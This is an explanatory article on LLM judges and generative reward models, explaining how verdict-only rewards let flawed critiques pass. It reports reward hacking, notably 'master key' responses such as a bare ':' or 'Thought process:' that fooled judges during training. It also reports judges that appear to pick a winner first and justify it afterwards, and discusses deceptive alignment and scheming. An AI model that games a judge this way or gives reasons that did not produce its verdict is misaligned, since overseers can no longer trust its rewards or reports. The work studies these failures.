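# False-Positive Reasoning in LLM Judges and the Process Rewards Meant to Reduce It

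## How a generative reward model judges and how it is trained

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to rank finished models and to train new ones. In training, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A judge usually writes a critique explaining why it prefers one answer to another, then gives its verdict. A judge trained to do this for use as a reward is called a generative reward model, or GenRM. It can reach the right verdict through a critique that is wrong or irrelevant, an error called false-positive reasoning. Standard judge training doesn't catch this error because it checks only the verdict.

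### Why models learn from preferences

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by repeatedly scoring its answers and updating it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, a short program can do the scoring by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers avoid the cost and noise of human grading but work only where a ground-truth answer or a precise specification exists. Many requests have neither, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give an example in *HelpSteer3-Preference*: no rule can easily verify the creativity, pace and plot of an engaging story.

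A reader can say which of two stories she prefers even if she could never write down a rule for a good story. Developers therefore collect preferences, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. They train a reward model to predict the labels, and it can then score as many new answers as training requires. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), another model, called the policy, learns from these scores.

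### One number, or reasons and a verdict

The older kind of reward model is scalar. Its builders take a language model and, as *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes, replace the layer that produces words with one that produces a single number. They usually fit that number to the preference data with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it in this way, where $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

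$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Training pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the rejected one's.

Such a score comes without reasons, as an example from *RM-Bench* by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) shows. They gave a scalar model three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A version with one word changed, so that it wrongly named quantum entanglement, scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. By the formula above, the correct answer has about a 50% chance of being preferred to the first wrong one and about a 46% chance against the second. Liu and colleagues attribute the third answer's high score to its length, which is plausible, but the model's output includes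 no reasoning to check.

A generative reward model keeps the layer that produces words and writes out its assessment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, prefer this design because scalar models are opaque, though they also criticize the reasoning of earlier generative models as often superficial. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, use the term "semi-scalar" for hybrids that write a critique and attach a separately computed number. They also note that generated text lets a developer sample several different critiques of the same answers and combine the results by vote, whereas a scalar model mostly returns the same number every time. Writing the critiques makes a generative judge slower.

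Whether written reasoning improves a judge's verdicts depends on the task. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares a judge that reasons before its verdict with one that gives the verdict directly, both trained on the same data from the same 32-billion-parameter model. On the reasoning items of RewardBench, an older collection of preference pairs, the reasoning judge picked the better answer 98.3% of the time, against 90.9% for the direct judge. Over the whole benchmark the scores were closer, at 91.2% and 90.4%, and on the hard chat items the direct judge did better, with 85.1% against 81.1%.

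### The pairwise task

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, set out the judging task in a compact notation. A training item is $(x, y_a, y_b, l)$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two answers, and the label $l \in \{a, b\}$ marks the better one. The judge $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, sees everything except the label and generates a judgement

$$\tau = (c, \hat{l}) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_a, y_b).$$

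The verdict $\hat{l}$ is again either $a$ or $b$. The symbol $c$ stands for all the text before the verdict, which is mostly the critique but may include the judge's own attempt to solve the problem.

In the cat example, $x$ would be the request for an explanation, $y_a$ the answer about superposition, $y_b$ the answer about entanglement, and $l = a$. A good critique would include the point that the cat illustrates one system in two states at once, while entanglement links separate particles. The verdict would follow in a fixed format. RM-R1, for instance, has to put the letter A or B between two answer tags, so that a simple program can extract it without interpreting the critique.

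The judge has only two possible verdicts, so random guessing is right half the time. Judges also often have a position bias, meaning the verdict can flip when the two answers swap places. Some developers therefore present every pair in both orders.

### The outcome reward

Given the label, the simplest way to score a judgement is to check its verdict:

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

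This is the outcome reward, and its formula does not include the critique $c$. Some developers use $-1$ instead of 0 for a wrong verdict, which makes no difference under the training method described below.

An outcome reward is attractive because it needs only labels. The obvious alternative is to train a judge to imitate good critiques, which someone must write or a stronger model must generate. The outcome reward can also work much better than imitation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on pairs of stories, with labels from a larger judge that had itself learned from Reddit votes. Before training, the small judge agreed with those labels 60.0% of the time. Imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised agreement to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 for the verdict raised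 it to 83.2%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on verdicts as the mainstream way to train generative reward models. The method was still common in November 2026, when Chen, Zhao and colleagues proposed a judge named STEP-GRM as an alternative in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. Both groups object that a judge can reach a correct verdict through a bad critique.

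### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of the work on judges uses the reward to update the judge's parameters through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same item as the estimate.

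1. Take one item and let the current judge generate a group of judgements of it. Eight is a typical number.
2. Compute the reward $r_i$ of each judgement.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgement's advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. Assign that one advantage to every token of the judgement, a token being a word or a piece of a word.
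5. Update the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

To keep the update small, training caps how far a single step can move a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the judge evaluates the cat item four times, giving the correct verdict A three times and the wrong verdict B once. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

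| Judgement | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 2 | A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 3 | A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 4 | B | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The three correct judgements receive the same advantage because it depends only on reward, and their rewards are equal. Every token in the first two critiques gets +0.58, even if the first explained the physics and the second only praised the style of answer A. The original version of GRPO also gives long and short critiques the same total weight, because it averages over the tokens of each judgement.

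Changing the size of the reward does not help. With $+1$ and $-1$ in place of 1 and 0, the mean becomes 0.5, the standard deviation 0.87, and the advantage of a correct judgement is again 0.58. Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct judgements whenever the majority of the judge's verdicts was right in both answer orders, hoping to reduce position bias. But within any one group, the bonus doubled either all the correct rewards or none of them. Rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 0 also give a correct judgement an advantage of 0.58, so the bonus cancelled out, and they attribute none of the judge's improvement to it. A reward can favour one correct judgement over another only if it differs between them. Process rewards are meant to create this difference by scoring the critique.

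The same arithmetic determines which items the judge can learn from. If all four verdicts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the reward provides no training signal for that item. If only one of the four is right, that verdict gets an advantage of +1.73. Developers often select items of medium difficulty for this reason. Before starting reinforcement learning for STEP-GRM, Chen and colleagues kept only pairs that the judge had got right in two to six of eight attempts.

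### Judges trained on the outcome reward

Four judges from 2025 serve as the usual points of comparison in later work.

- **RM-R1**, which Chen, Li and colleagues built in sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters, writes its own grading criteria for chat prompts and its own solution for reasoning prompts before it compares the answers; most versions first imitated reasoning from stronger models and then went through GRPO.
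- **RRM**, the judge of *Reward Reasoning Model*, comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters and learned through GRPO without any example critiques for judging, although its starting models had already learned to reason at length.
- **DeepSeek-GRM**, the 27-billion-parameter judge of Liu, Wang and colleagues, writes principles and critiques and then scores each answer from 1 to 10, and in training on two or more answers it earns its reward only if the best one gets the highest score.
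- **J1**, which Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained at 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs, combines the reward for a correct verdict with one for being correct in both answer orders.

### The benchmarks

Researchers compare judges by accuracy, the share of items on which the verdict matches the label. A handful of datasets recur.

- **RewardBench 2** has 1,865 prompts in six domains, among them factuality, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.
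- **RM-Bench** has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each sets a right answer against a wrong one, often with only a subtle error, and both answers exist in a concise, a detailed and a formatted version, to test whether style sways the verdict.
- **JudgeBench** consists of 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, matched an objectively correct answer with a subtly wrong one from the same model, and they count contradictory verdicts in the two answer orders as errors.
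- **PPE-Preference** is the human-preference half of a benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It holds 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and covers 20 models and more than 121 languages.
- **HelpSteer3-Preference** contains 40,476 pairs on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks, and researchers use it for training as well as testing. Three to five people judged each pair, and each of them also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words, so the dataset records human reasons alongside the human labels.

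## What counts as false-positive reasoning

A judge's verdict and its critique can each be right or wrong, so a judgement can turn out in four ways.

| | Critique sound | Critique unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict matches the label** | The judge picks the better answer and explains why it is better. | **False-positive reasoning.** The judge picks the better answer, but its critique is wrong, irrelevant or misses the deciding point. |
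| **Verdict differs from the label** | The judge describes the answers well and still picks the other one. Either it drew the wrong conclusion or the label is doubtful. | An ordinary error. The judge misreads the answers and picks the worse one. |

A judgement is a "positive" here if its verdict passes the check, and a false positive if the verdict passes but the reasoning behind it is bad. The outcome reward is the same for both cells in the top row.

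A program can check a verdict against a label, but no formula determines whether a critique is sound, and researchers use somewhat different tests. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a meta-judge, a model that assesses another judge's critique. The meta-judge reads a reference critique, picks out the "core decisive factors" behind the preference, and checks whether the judge's critique explicitly names them, in any wording. A critique fails if it misses the decisive factors, invents reasons, contradicts the reference, or offers only a vague remark such as "A is more detailed than B".

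*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of key points that a good critique should make. A checking model marks each point as matched, missing (which includes points only partly made) or incorrect, which separates omissions from errors. But the labels apply only to listed points, so a critique that makes all of them and adds an invented one would get full marks, though it would fail the R-Align test.

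*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a third test, in which some answers cite a document that a newer one has replaced. The judge gets credit only if it names that document and says the fault is that it has been replaced. A judge that just calls the fault a "content error" gets no credit, because it has noticed a problem without identifying it. On all three tests, a critique is sound only if the difference or fault it names is real and is the one that matters.

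### Three examples

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, as judges of advertisements. The user wanted powerful ads for "Tips", with the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and set a limit of 100. Answer A offered four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offered three labelled options under a heading that promised ads of under 100 characters. A human expert preferred B and made four points:

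- A never mentions the name Tips.
- A uses hashtags, which are inappropriate for ads.
- A breaks the limit if the hashtags count. Its first slogan runs to 119 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The last point counts against B, the answer the expert preferred.

Both models chose B. o3-mini cited B's "Under 100 Characters" heading, its emoji and its clearly labelled options. None of these matches the expert's points, so o3-mini recovered 0 of 4. Its remark about the limit comes close, but it credited B for claiming to be short and never checked the length of either answer. The remark would have applied equally to A if A had put the same heading above its overlong slogans. o3 identified that A broke the limit, that A never named the product and that B left out playing in advance. It recovered 3 of 4, missing only the hashtags.

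Lai and colleagues illustrate the error with a user who writes that their presentation went terribly and they froze in front of everyone. Answer A sympathises, then gives three pieces of advice in bullet points. Answer B explains that public speaking anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge prefers A because bullet points are easier to scan than a dense paragraph. The reference critique also favours A, but for its empathy, and describes B as clinical and insensitive. Nothing in the judge's critique is false, but it would give no reason to prefer A if B's lecture had also been in bullet points.

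A third example comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* by Wang and colleagues, where the prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI's weak leadership. The judge calls both answers factually correct and picks A for its structure. In the human critique, A is better because B is historically inaccurate. Blaming the king is arguably a lopsided interpretation rather than a factual error, but the judge still missed the weakness that decided the human preference.

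### Kinds of flaw

The French Revolution critique contains a false statement, while the presentation critique is true but trivial. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls trivial critiques "nitpicky" and gives an example with two messages to a friend who has lost his job. The judge complains that "I'm so sorry to hear" sounds too somber and picks the breezier message, which minimises the friend's pain according to the human critique. The example therefore looks more like a wrong verdict than false-positive reasoning, but it does illustrate nitpicking, because the judge objects to one phrase and overlooks that the message it prefers tells the friend not to "stress too much".

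Critiques can also be vague or one-sided, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* sorts such flaws with seven tags, F1 to F7. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, tags each reason in a judge's list. The right-hand column of the table gives a made-up reason for each tag, based on the Schrödinger's cat pair from the previous section, in which answer A correctly names superposition and answer B wrongly names entanglement.

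| Tag | What is wrong with the reason | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Style only | It concerns format, length or tone instead of content. | "A is shorter and easier to read." |
| F2 Generic correctness | It calls one answer more correct without citing evidence. | "A is more accurate." |
| F3 Generic relevance | It calls one answer more relevant without pointing to any content. | "A addresses the question better." |
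| F4 Single-sided praise | It praises one answer without comparing it to the other. | "A explains superposition clearly." |
| F5 Unfalsifiable | Nobody could confirm or refute it from the two answers. | "A would stay with a reader for longer." |
| F6 Non sequitur | Its conclusion does not follow from its premises. | "A sounds confident, so its physics is right." |
| F7 Contradiction | It conflicts with another statement in the same critique. | "B makes an error", after "both answers are accurate". |

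A reason with none of these flaws would be that B names entanglement although the cat illustrates superposition.

The same paper also sorts reasons into three broader groups. An evidence-grounded reason cites something specific, such as the exact place of an error. A criterion-grounded reason names a standard without showing where an answer falls short of it, as in "the code has a logical error". A generic reason could apply to almost any pair, as in "Response B is more detailed". Criterion-grounded reasons are the hardest to assess because they sound expert and may well be true, but give no sign that the judge found the problem.

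The tags have limits as a definition of unsound reasoning. Each tag applies to a single reason, so a critique can earn an F1 for opening with a remark about style and still go on to name the deciding point. None of the seven descriptions fits a reason that is specific and comparative but false, such as a claim that B gets the date of the thought experiment wrong when B gives no date. The tags also don't show when a critique leaves out the deciding point. They identify visibly thin reasoning, but finding false or missing points requires comparing the critique with the answers themselves or with a trusted account of them.

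### Errors that are easy to confuse with it

**A false-positive verdict** occurs when a judge assessing one answer at a time accepts a wrong one. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, uses "false positive" in this sense and finds that such verdicts make up roughly 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges. Checking the verdict against the label would catch this error, but not false-positive reasoning, where the verdict is right.

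*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known false-positive verdicts. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replies YES or NO to whether the response agrees with the reference. During one training run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding it.

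Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such empty responses, which they call "master keys", on a range of judges and five sets of reasoning questions. Some of the keys were single punctuation marks. The table shows how often five general-purpose models, all released by mid-2025, accepted two of the keys on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Response is only ":" | Response is only "Thought process:" |
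|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Judges trained for this kind of checking were also vulnerable. General-Verifier, for example, accepted a single blank space as a solution to 66.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. Asking judges to reason step by step or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but more training did. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on the mixture accepted almost none of the master keys, although the added data did not contain the keys.

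**A solver's lucky answer** has the same structure as false-positive reasoning, but the flawed reasoning is in a solution rather than in a judge's assessment of two solutions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that language models can reach correct final answers through incorrect reasoning. Both errors can occur in one judgement, because some judges solve the problem themselves before they compare the answers. If such a judge makes a mistake in its own derivation, reaches the right result by luck and picks the answer that agrees with it, the judgement is also a case of false-positive reasoning.

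**An overrated step** is an incorrect step that a model scores as correct when it grades a solution line by line. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to overrate steps "overcredit bias" in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. One of the scorers they list, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones, so it passed more than two thirds of the incorrect steps. Each of those passes is a false-positive verdict on a single step, whether or not the scorer gives reasons.

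**An unfaithful critique** is the hardest of the four to separate from false-positive reasoning. A critique is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) test for this by changing only the texts' source labels, which should make no difference. They showed five small open-weight judges two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program, and then swapped the labels. The judges rewrote much of their explanations even where the verdict stayed the same.

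Soundness depends on how well a critique evaluates the two answers, and faithfulness on how accurately it reports the real cause of the verdict. A judge could always pick the first answer and then write an excellent critique of the pair. When the first answer was better, the verdict would be correct and the critique sound, but the critique would be unfaithful because the order of the answers decided the verdict. A critique can also be faithful but unsound, as o3-mini's was if emoji really swayed its verdict.

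Comparing a critique with a reference therefore can't show whether the critique is faithful. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* interprets single-sided praise as a sign that a judge "often decides the winner first" and justifies the choice afterwards. That is plausible, but a critique looks the same whether the decision or the reasoning came first. Establishing the order would require intervening on the judge, as Tapwal and colleagues do.

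### The names in use

Researchers began to describe this error at almost the same time and gave it several names. Lai and colleagues call it "spurious correctness". *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls it "outcome-process inconsistency", where the process is the critique, and *EnGRICH* adopts the term. Both papers use it for correct verdicts with flawed critiques, though taken literally it would also cover sound critiques with wrong verdicts. When discussing training, both also use "spurious successes" for lucky verdicts that earn undeserved rewards.

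*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls the error "deceptive alignment", which is misleading. The paper cites two earlier works for the term, *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and *Scheming AIs* by Joe Carlsmith (2023). In those works, the term describes a model that has acquired a goal its developers did not intend, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that they will not change that goal. Carlsmith asks whether models would do this to gain power later.

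A judge can learn to praise bullet points because superficial cues often lead to the right verdict, without having a hidden goal or understanding its situation. The flaws in o3-mini's critique are obvious to anyone who reads it next to the ads. A model that was deceptive in the older sense would have good reason to write sound critiques for as long as its developers were checking them, which would put it in the top left cell of the table. The rate of false-positive reasoning is therefore not evidence for or against scheming.

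Spurious correctness is a property of a single judgement, but in the newer usage, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* applies "deceptive alignment" mainly to whole models, when their verdicts match people's verdicts much more often than their reasons match people's reasons.

### Hard cases

**Two valid reasons for one preference.** Suppose a judge prefers the first answer about the French Revolution because the second never mentions the state's finances. This reason is true and important, but a strict comparison would mark the judge's critique as unsound because the human critique gave a different reason. Lai and colleagues accept that a preference can have several valid justifications, but they think the problem is small in practice because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail their check. However, Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference critiques for their benchmark and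 served as the meta-judge, which weakens this argument. The low failure rates may show that strong models tend to give the same reasons as Gemini, even if other valid reasons exist.

It seems better to treat the reference critique as evidence of what a sound critique would contain, and to count a critique as sound if it gives a different reason that is true and important enough. But someone then has to assess that reason on its merits, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary.

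Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, avoid this problem by building pairs with a known difference. GPT-4o expands a correct answer into a short explanation and writes a flawed version with one planted error, which may be an invented fact, a reversed inference, an overclaim or an omission. When the verdict is correct, another model checks whether the critique identifies the relevant error or point of comparison or merely restates the verdict. Planting a single error makes "the deciding point" precise, but that precision does not carry over to pairs from real use, which seldom differ in only one respect.

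**The right points with the wrong weight.** A judge of the ads could list all four of the expert's points and then conclude that B wins because of A's hashtags. Its critique would be complete and contain no false statements. But a judge that gives hashtags the most weight will choose badly on the next pair if the answer without hashtags is the one that leaves out the product. If a sound critique must base its verdict on the deciding point, this one is unsound, though a test that only counts recovered points would give it full marks.

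Experts can also disagree about whether a piece of reasoning makes the decisive point. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion and discussed good faith but did not name Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. One examiner wrote that the reasoning omitted the provision, while the other wrote that the reasoning supported the conclusion and that the provision was implicit. The same question arises for a judge's critique. The R-Align instructions require the critique to identify the decisive factor explicitly, which matches the stricter examiner's view.

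**A sound critique against a doubtful label.** The two-by-two table treats the label as correct, but labels record people's preferences, and people disagree. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a creative-writing test set for which three people annotated each of 350 pairs. Only the 207 pairs on which all three agreed were kept, so about two fifths had no agreed answer. If a judge describes such a pair accurately but prefers the answer labeled worse, it falls in the bottom left cell, though it may have made no mistake.

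Published results seem to contain almost no cases of a wrong verdict with a sound critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a wrong verdict nearly always comes with a flawed critique. This finding is partly a product of the method, which counts a critique as good if it resembles the human critique. The human critique usually argues for the labelled answer, so a critique that argues for the other answer is unlikely to resemble it, even if it is accurate.

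Doubtful labels can also make a bad critique look sound. Two of the three datasets in the R-Align benchmark had labels but no human explanations, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write the reference critiques. They instructed the model to explain why the labelled answer was better, not to decide which answer was. If it found no important difference, it was to explain how minor factors such as tone or brevity justified the label. When two answers are about equally good and the label is nearly random, the reference critique may rest on formatting, and a judge that favours an answer for its bullet points will then pass the check.

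## Why rewarding only the verdict lets flawed reasoning through

The usual explanation of false-positive reasoning comes from Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. It has four steps.

1. A pairwise verdict has only two possible values, A and B.
2. A judge with a wrong or irrelevant critique will therefore often give the correct verdict anyway.
3. The outcome reward depends only on the verdict, so a correct verdict earns the same reward whether the critique is good or bad.
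4. Training makes both kinds of critique more likely. If bad critiques are easier to produce, they can gradually replace the good ones.

Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where a problem with a numerical answer has so many possible answers that a faulty derivation seldom ends on the right one. When a mathematics question has few possible answers, as in multiple-choice or true/false, developers often drop it from training or rewrite it as a fill-in-the-blank question. They can't do the same with a pairwise comparison, because the task itself is to choose between two answers.

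The paper also splits the probability of a judgement into two factors:

$$P(c, \hat{l} \mid x, y_a, y_b) = P(c \mid x, y_a, y_b) \cdot P(\hat{l} \mid x, y_a, y_b, c)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing the critique $c$, and the second is the probability of giving the verdict $\hat{l}$ after that critique. Training with GRPO changes both, because a correct verdict also makes the critique before it more likely. The paper labels only the second factor as supervised under an outcome reward, which is accurate in the sense that the reward checks only the verdict.

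*SEVA* (2026) makes the same complaint about models that check facts against sources, where a binary reward "pays for lucky guesses".

### How many correct verdicts are lucky

Suppose a judge reasons soundly on half of its items and always gets those right. On the other half, it writes an unsound critique and picks one of two answers at random. Out of 100 items, it gets 50 right through sound reasoning and about 25 right by luck. Its accuracy is about 75%, and about a third of its correct verdicts involve false-positive reasoning.

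More generally, let $s$ be the share of items with sound reasoning and $g$ the chance that an unsound critique ends in the correct verdict. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s + (1-s)\,g, \qquad \text{false-positive share} = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

If the judge guesses among $k$ equally likely answers, $g = 1/k$. In the table, $s$ stays at one half and only $k$ changes.

| Possible answers | Accuracy | Share of correct verdicts that are lucky |
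|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 25% |
| 4 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 55% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |

The share of correct verdicts that are lucky also depends on how good the judge is. With two possible answers, a judge that reasons soundly on 80% of items and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 90%, and 11% of its correct verdicts are lucky. If it reasons soundly on only 20%, its accuracy is 60% and two thirds of its correct verdicts are lucky.

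This makes training items harder to choose. Developers prefer items of medium difficulty, but with two possible verdicts, a judge that gets an item right about half the time may be guessing. For STEP-GRM, Chen and colleagues kept items that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. That filter would keep 93% of the items on which a judge guessed at random every time.

The arithmetic assumes that sound reasoning always leads to the correct verdict, unsound reasoning amounts to a random guess, and all answers are equally likely. None of these assumptions is quite true. Some labels are doubtful, so a sound critique can end in a verdict that counts as wrong. In mathematics, answers such as 0 and 1 come up more often than 617, so the 0.1% figure is too low for real problems. The random-guess assumption matters most for judges, because a judge that hasn't compared the content of two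 answers can still do better than chance.

### Cues that beat chance

People often prefer longer or better formatted answers, partly because these also tend to be more thorough. Suppose a judge comparing two answers reasons soundly half the time and is always right when it does. If it guesses at random the rest of the time, its accuracy is 75%, and 33% of its correct verdicts rest on unsound reasoning. If it picks the longer answer instead of guessing, and this is right 70% of the time, its accuracy rises to 85%, and the share of correct verdicts that rest on unsound reasoning rises to 41%. The judge scores higher on a benchmark, although it reasons soundly no more often than before.

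Such cues are also harder to train away than random guesses. Suppose half of the judge's attempts at an item use sound reasoning and the other half are coin-flip guesses. The sound attempts always earn 1 and the guesses earn 0.5 on average, so the sound attempts have the higher average advantage. Over many items, the outcome reward should therefore make sound reasoning more common, which is the best argument for expecting verdict-only training to work.

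A cue such as length gives the same verdict on every attempt at an item. If the longer answer is better, an attempt that checks the content and one that only compares length both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor checking the content. Only items where the longer answer is worse can correct the habit, and only if at least one attempt reaches the right verdict some other way. If all eight attempts follow the cue, all eight are wrong and the item provides no training signal.

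Rewarding only the verdict can even favour relying on a cue such as length over checking the answers. A small judge that tries to trace a program line by line may make a mistake and pick the worse answer. If tracing leads it to the correct verdict 65% of the time and going by length does so 70% of the time, outcome training will push it towards going by length.

### What outcome-only training did to critiques

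Three research groups compared critiques before and after outcome-only training. All three trained Qwen3 models and used HelpSteer3 data, so it is unclear how far their results extend to other models. Each group also proposed a process reward and used the outcome-only judge as its baseline.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang et al.) measured rationale consistency, roughly the share of a human expert's points that the judge's own reasons recover. On HelpSteer3-Atomic, a test set that splits the experts' reasons into separate points, rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108. On creative writing, which was further from the training data, it fell from 0.2385 to 0.1677, a relative drop of about 30%.

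The judge rewarded only for its verdict earned a steadily rising outcome reward during training. Its curve was nearly identical to that of a second judge, whose reward also depended on its reasons. But the first judge's score for its reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below the second judge's. On the training data, the first judge could therefore learn to pick the right answer about as well while its reasons got worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that it replaced laborious checks with easier cues that earned similar rewards.

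The paper's count of flawed reasons, which does not use the experts' lists, makes it unlikely that rationale consistency was lower because the judge had found valid reasons missing from those lists. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% before training to 61.97% after outcome-only training. Reasons about style alone and reasons that nobody could check also became more common. The untrained model had mostly cited concrete evidence, while the trained judge more often named a fault without locating it or made a remark that would fit almost any pair of answers.

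Chen and colleagues found more direct signs that judges fit their reasons to their verdicts. Their judge lists criteria, picks a winner or calls a tie on each one, then gives an overall verdict. Outcome-only training raised overall verdict accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%. But the judge's decisions on individual criteria became less accurate, falling from 58.62% to 54.28% on criteria that matched those of human reviewers. The match between the judge's criteria and the human ones also fell, from 30.18% to 27.43%.

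A judge that chose answer A first and then awarded it every criterion would produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with those of a separate model that is given one criterion at a time and never the overall verdict. When they trained the judge without a reward for agreeing with this model, agreement dropped sharply while the outcome reward kept rising.

Lai and colleagues report less uniform results in *R-Align*. They trained two judges, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on verdicts alone and measured the spurious correctness rate (S-Corr), the share of correct verdicts whose critique fails a meta-judge's check. The last column shows the share of all items where the verdict is correct and the critique passes the check.

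| Judge and test set | Accuracy, before → after | S-Corr, before → after | Correct with a sound critique, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% | 44.5% → 40.1% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% | 70.2% → 62.5% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% | 41.1% → 35.6% |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% | 39.5% → 40.4% |
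| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% | 62.4% → 66.1% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% | 34.1% → 33.5% |

The 14B judge clearly got worse at explaining its verdicts. Its accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points, while the share of items it got right for a sound reason fell by 4.4 to 7.7 points. The 8B judge's spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two sets, but these changes were small enough to be noise. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose enough that it got more items right for a sound reason than before. Outcome-only training therefore doesn't always damage critiques. The larger judge had lower spurious correctness on all three sets before training, but afterwards the two judges were within about three points of each other, so the larger one may have declined more because it started out better.

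If sound critiques always led to correct verdicts, the formula above implies that the 14B judge's unsound critiques on HelpSteer3 reached the correct verdict roughly 53% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. That would fit a judge that got better at using cues while reasoning soundly less often. The estimate depends on the meta-judge, which may reject some critiques that give a different but valid reason.

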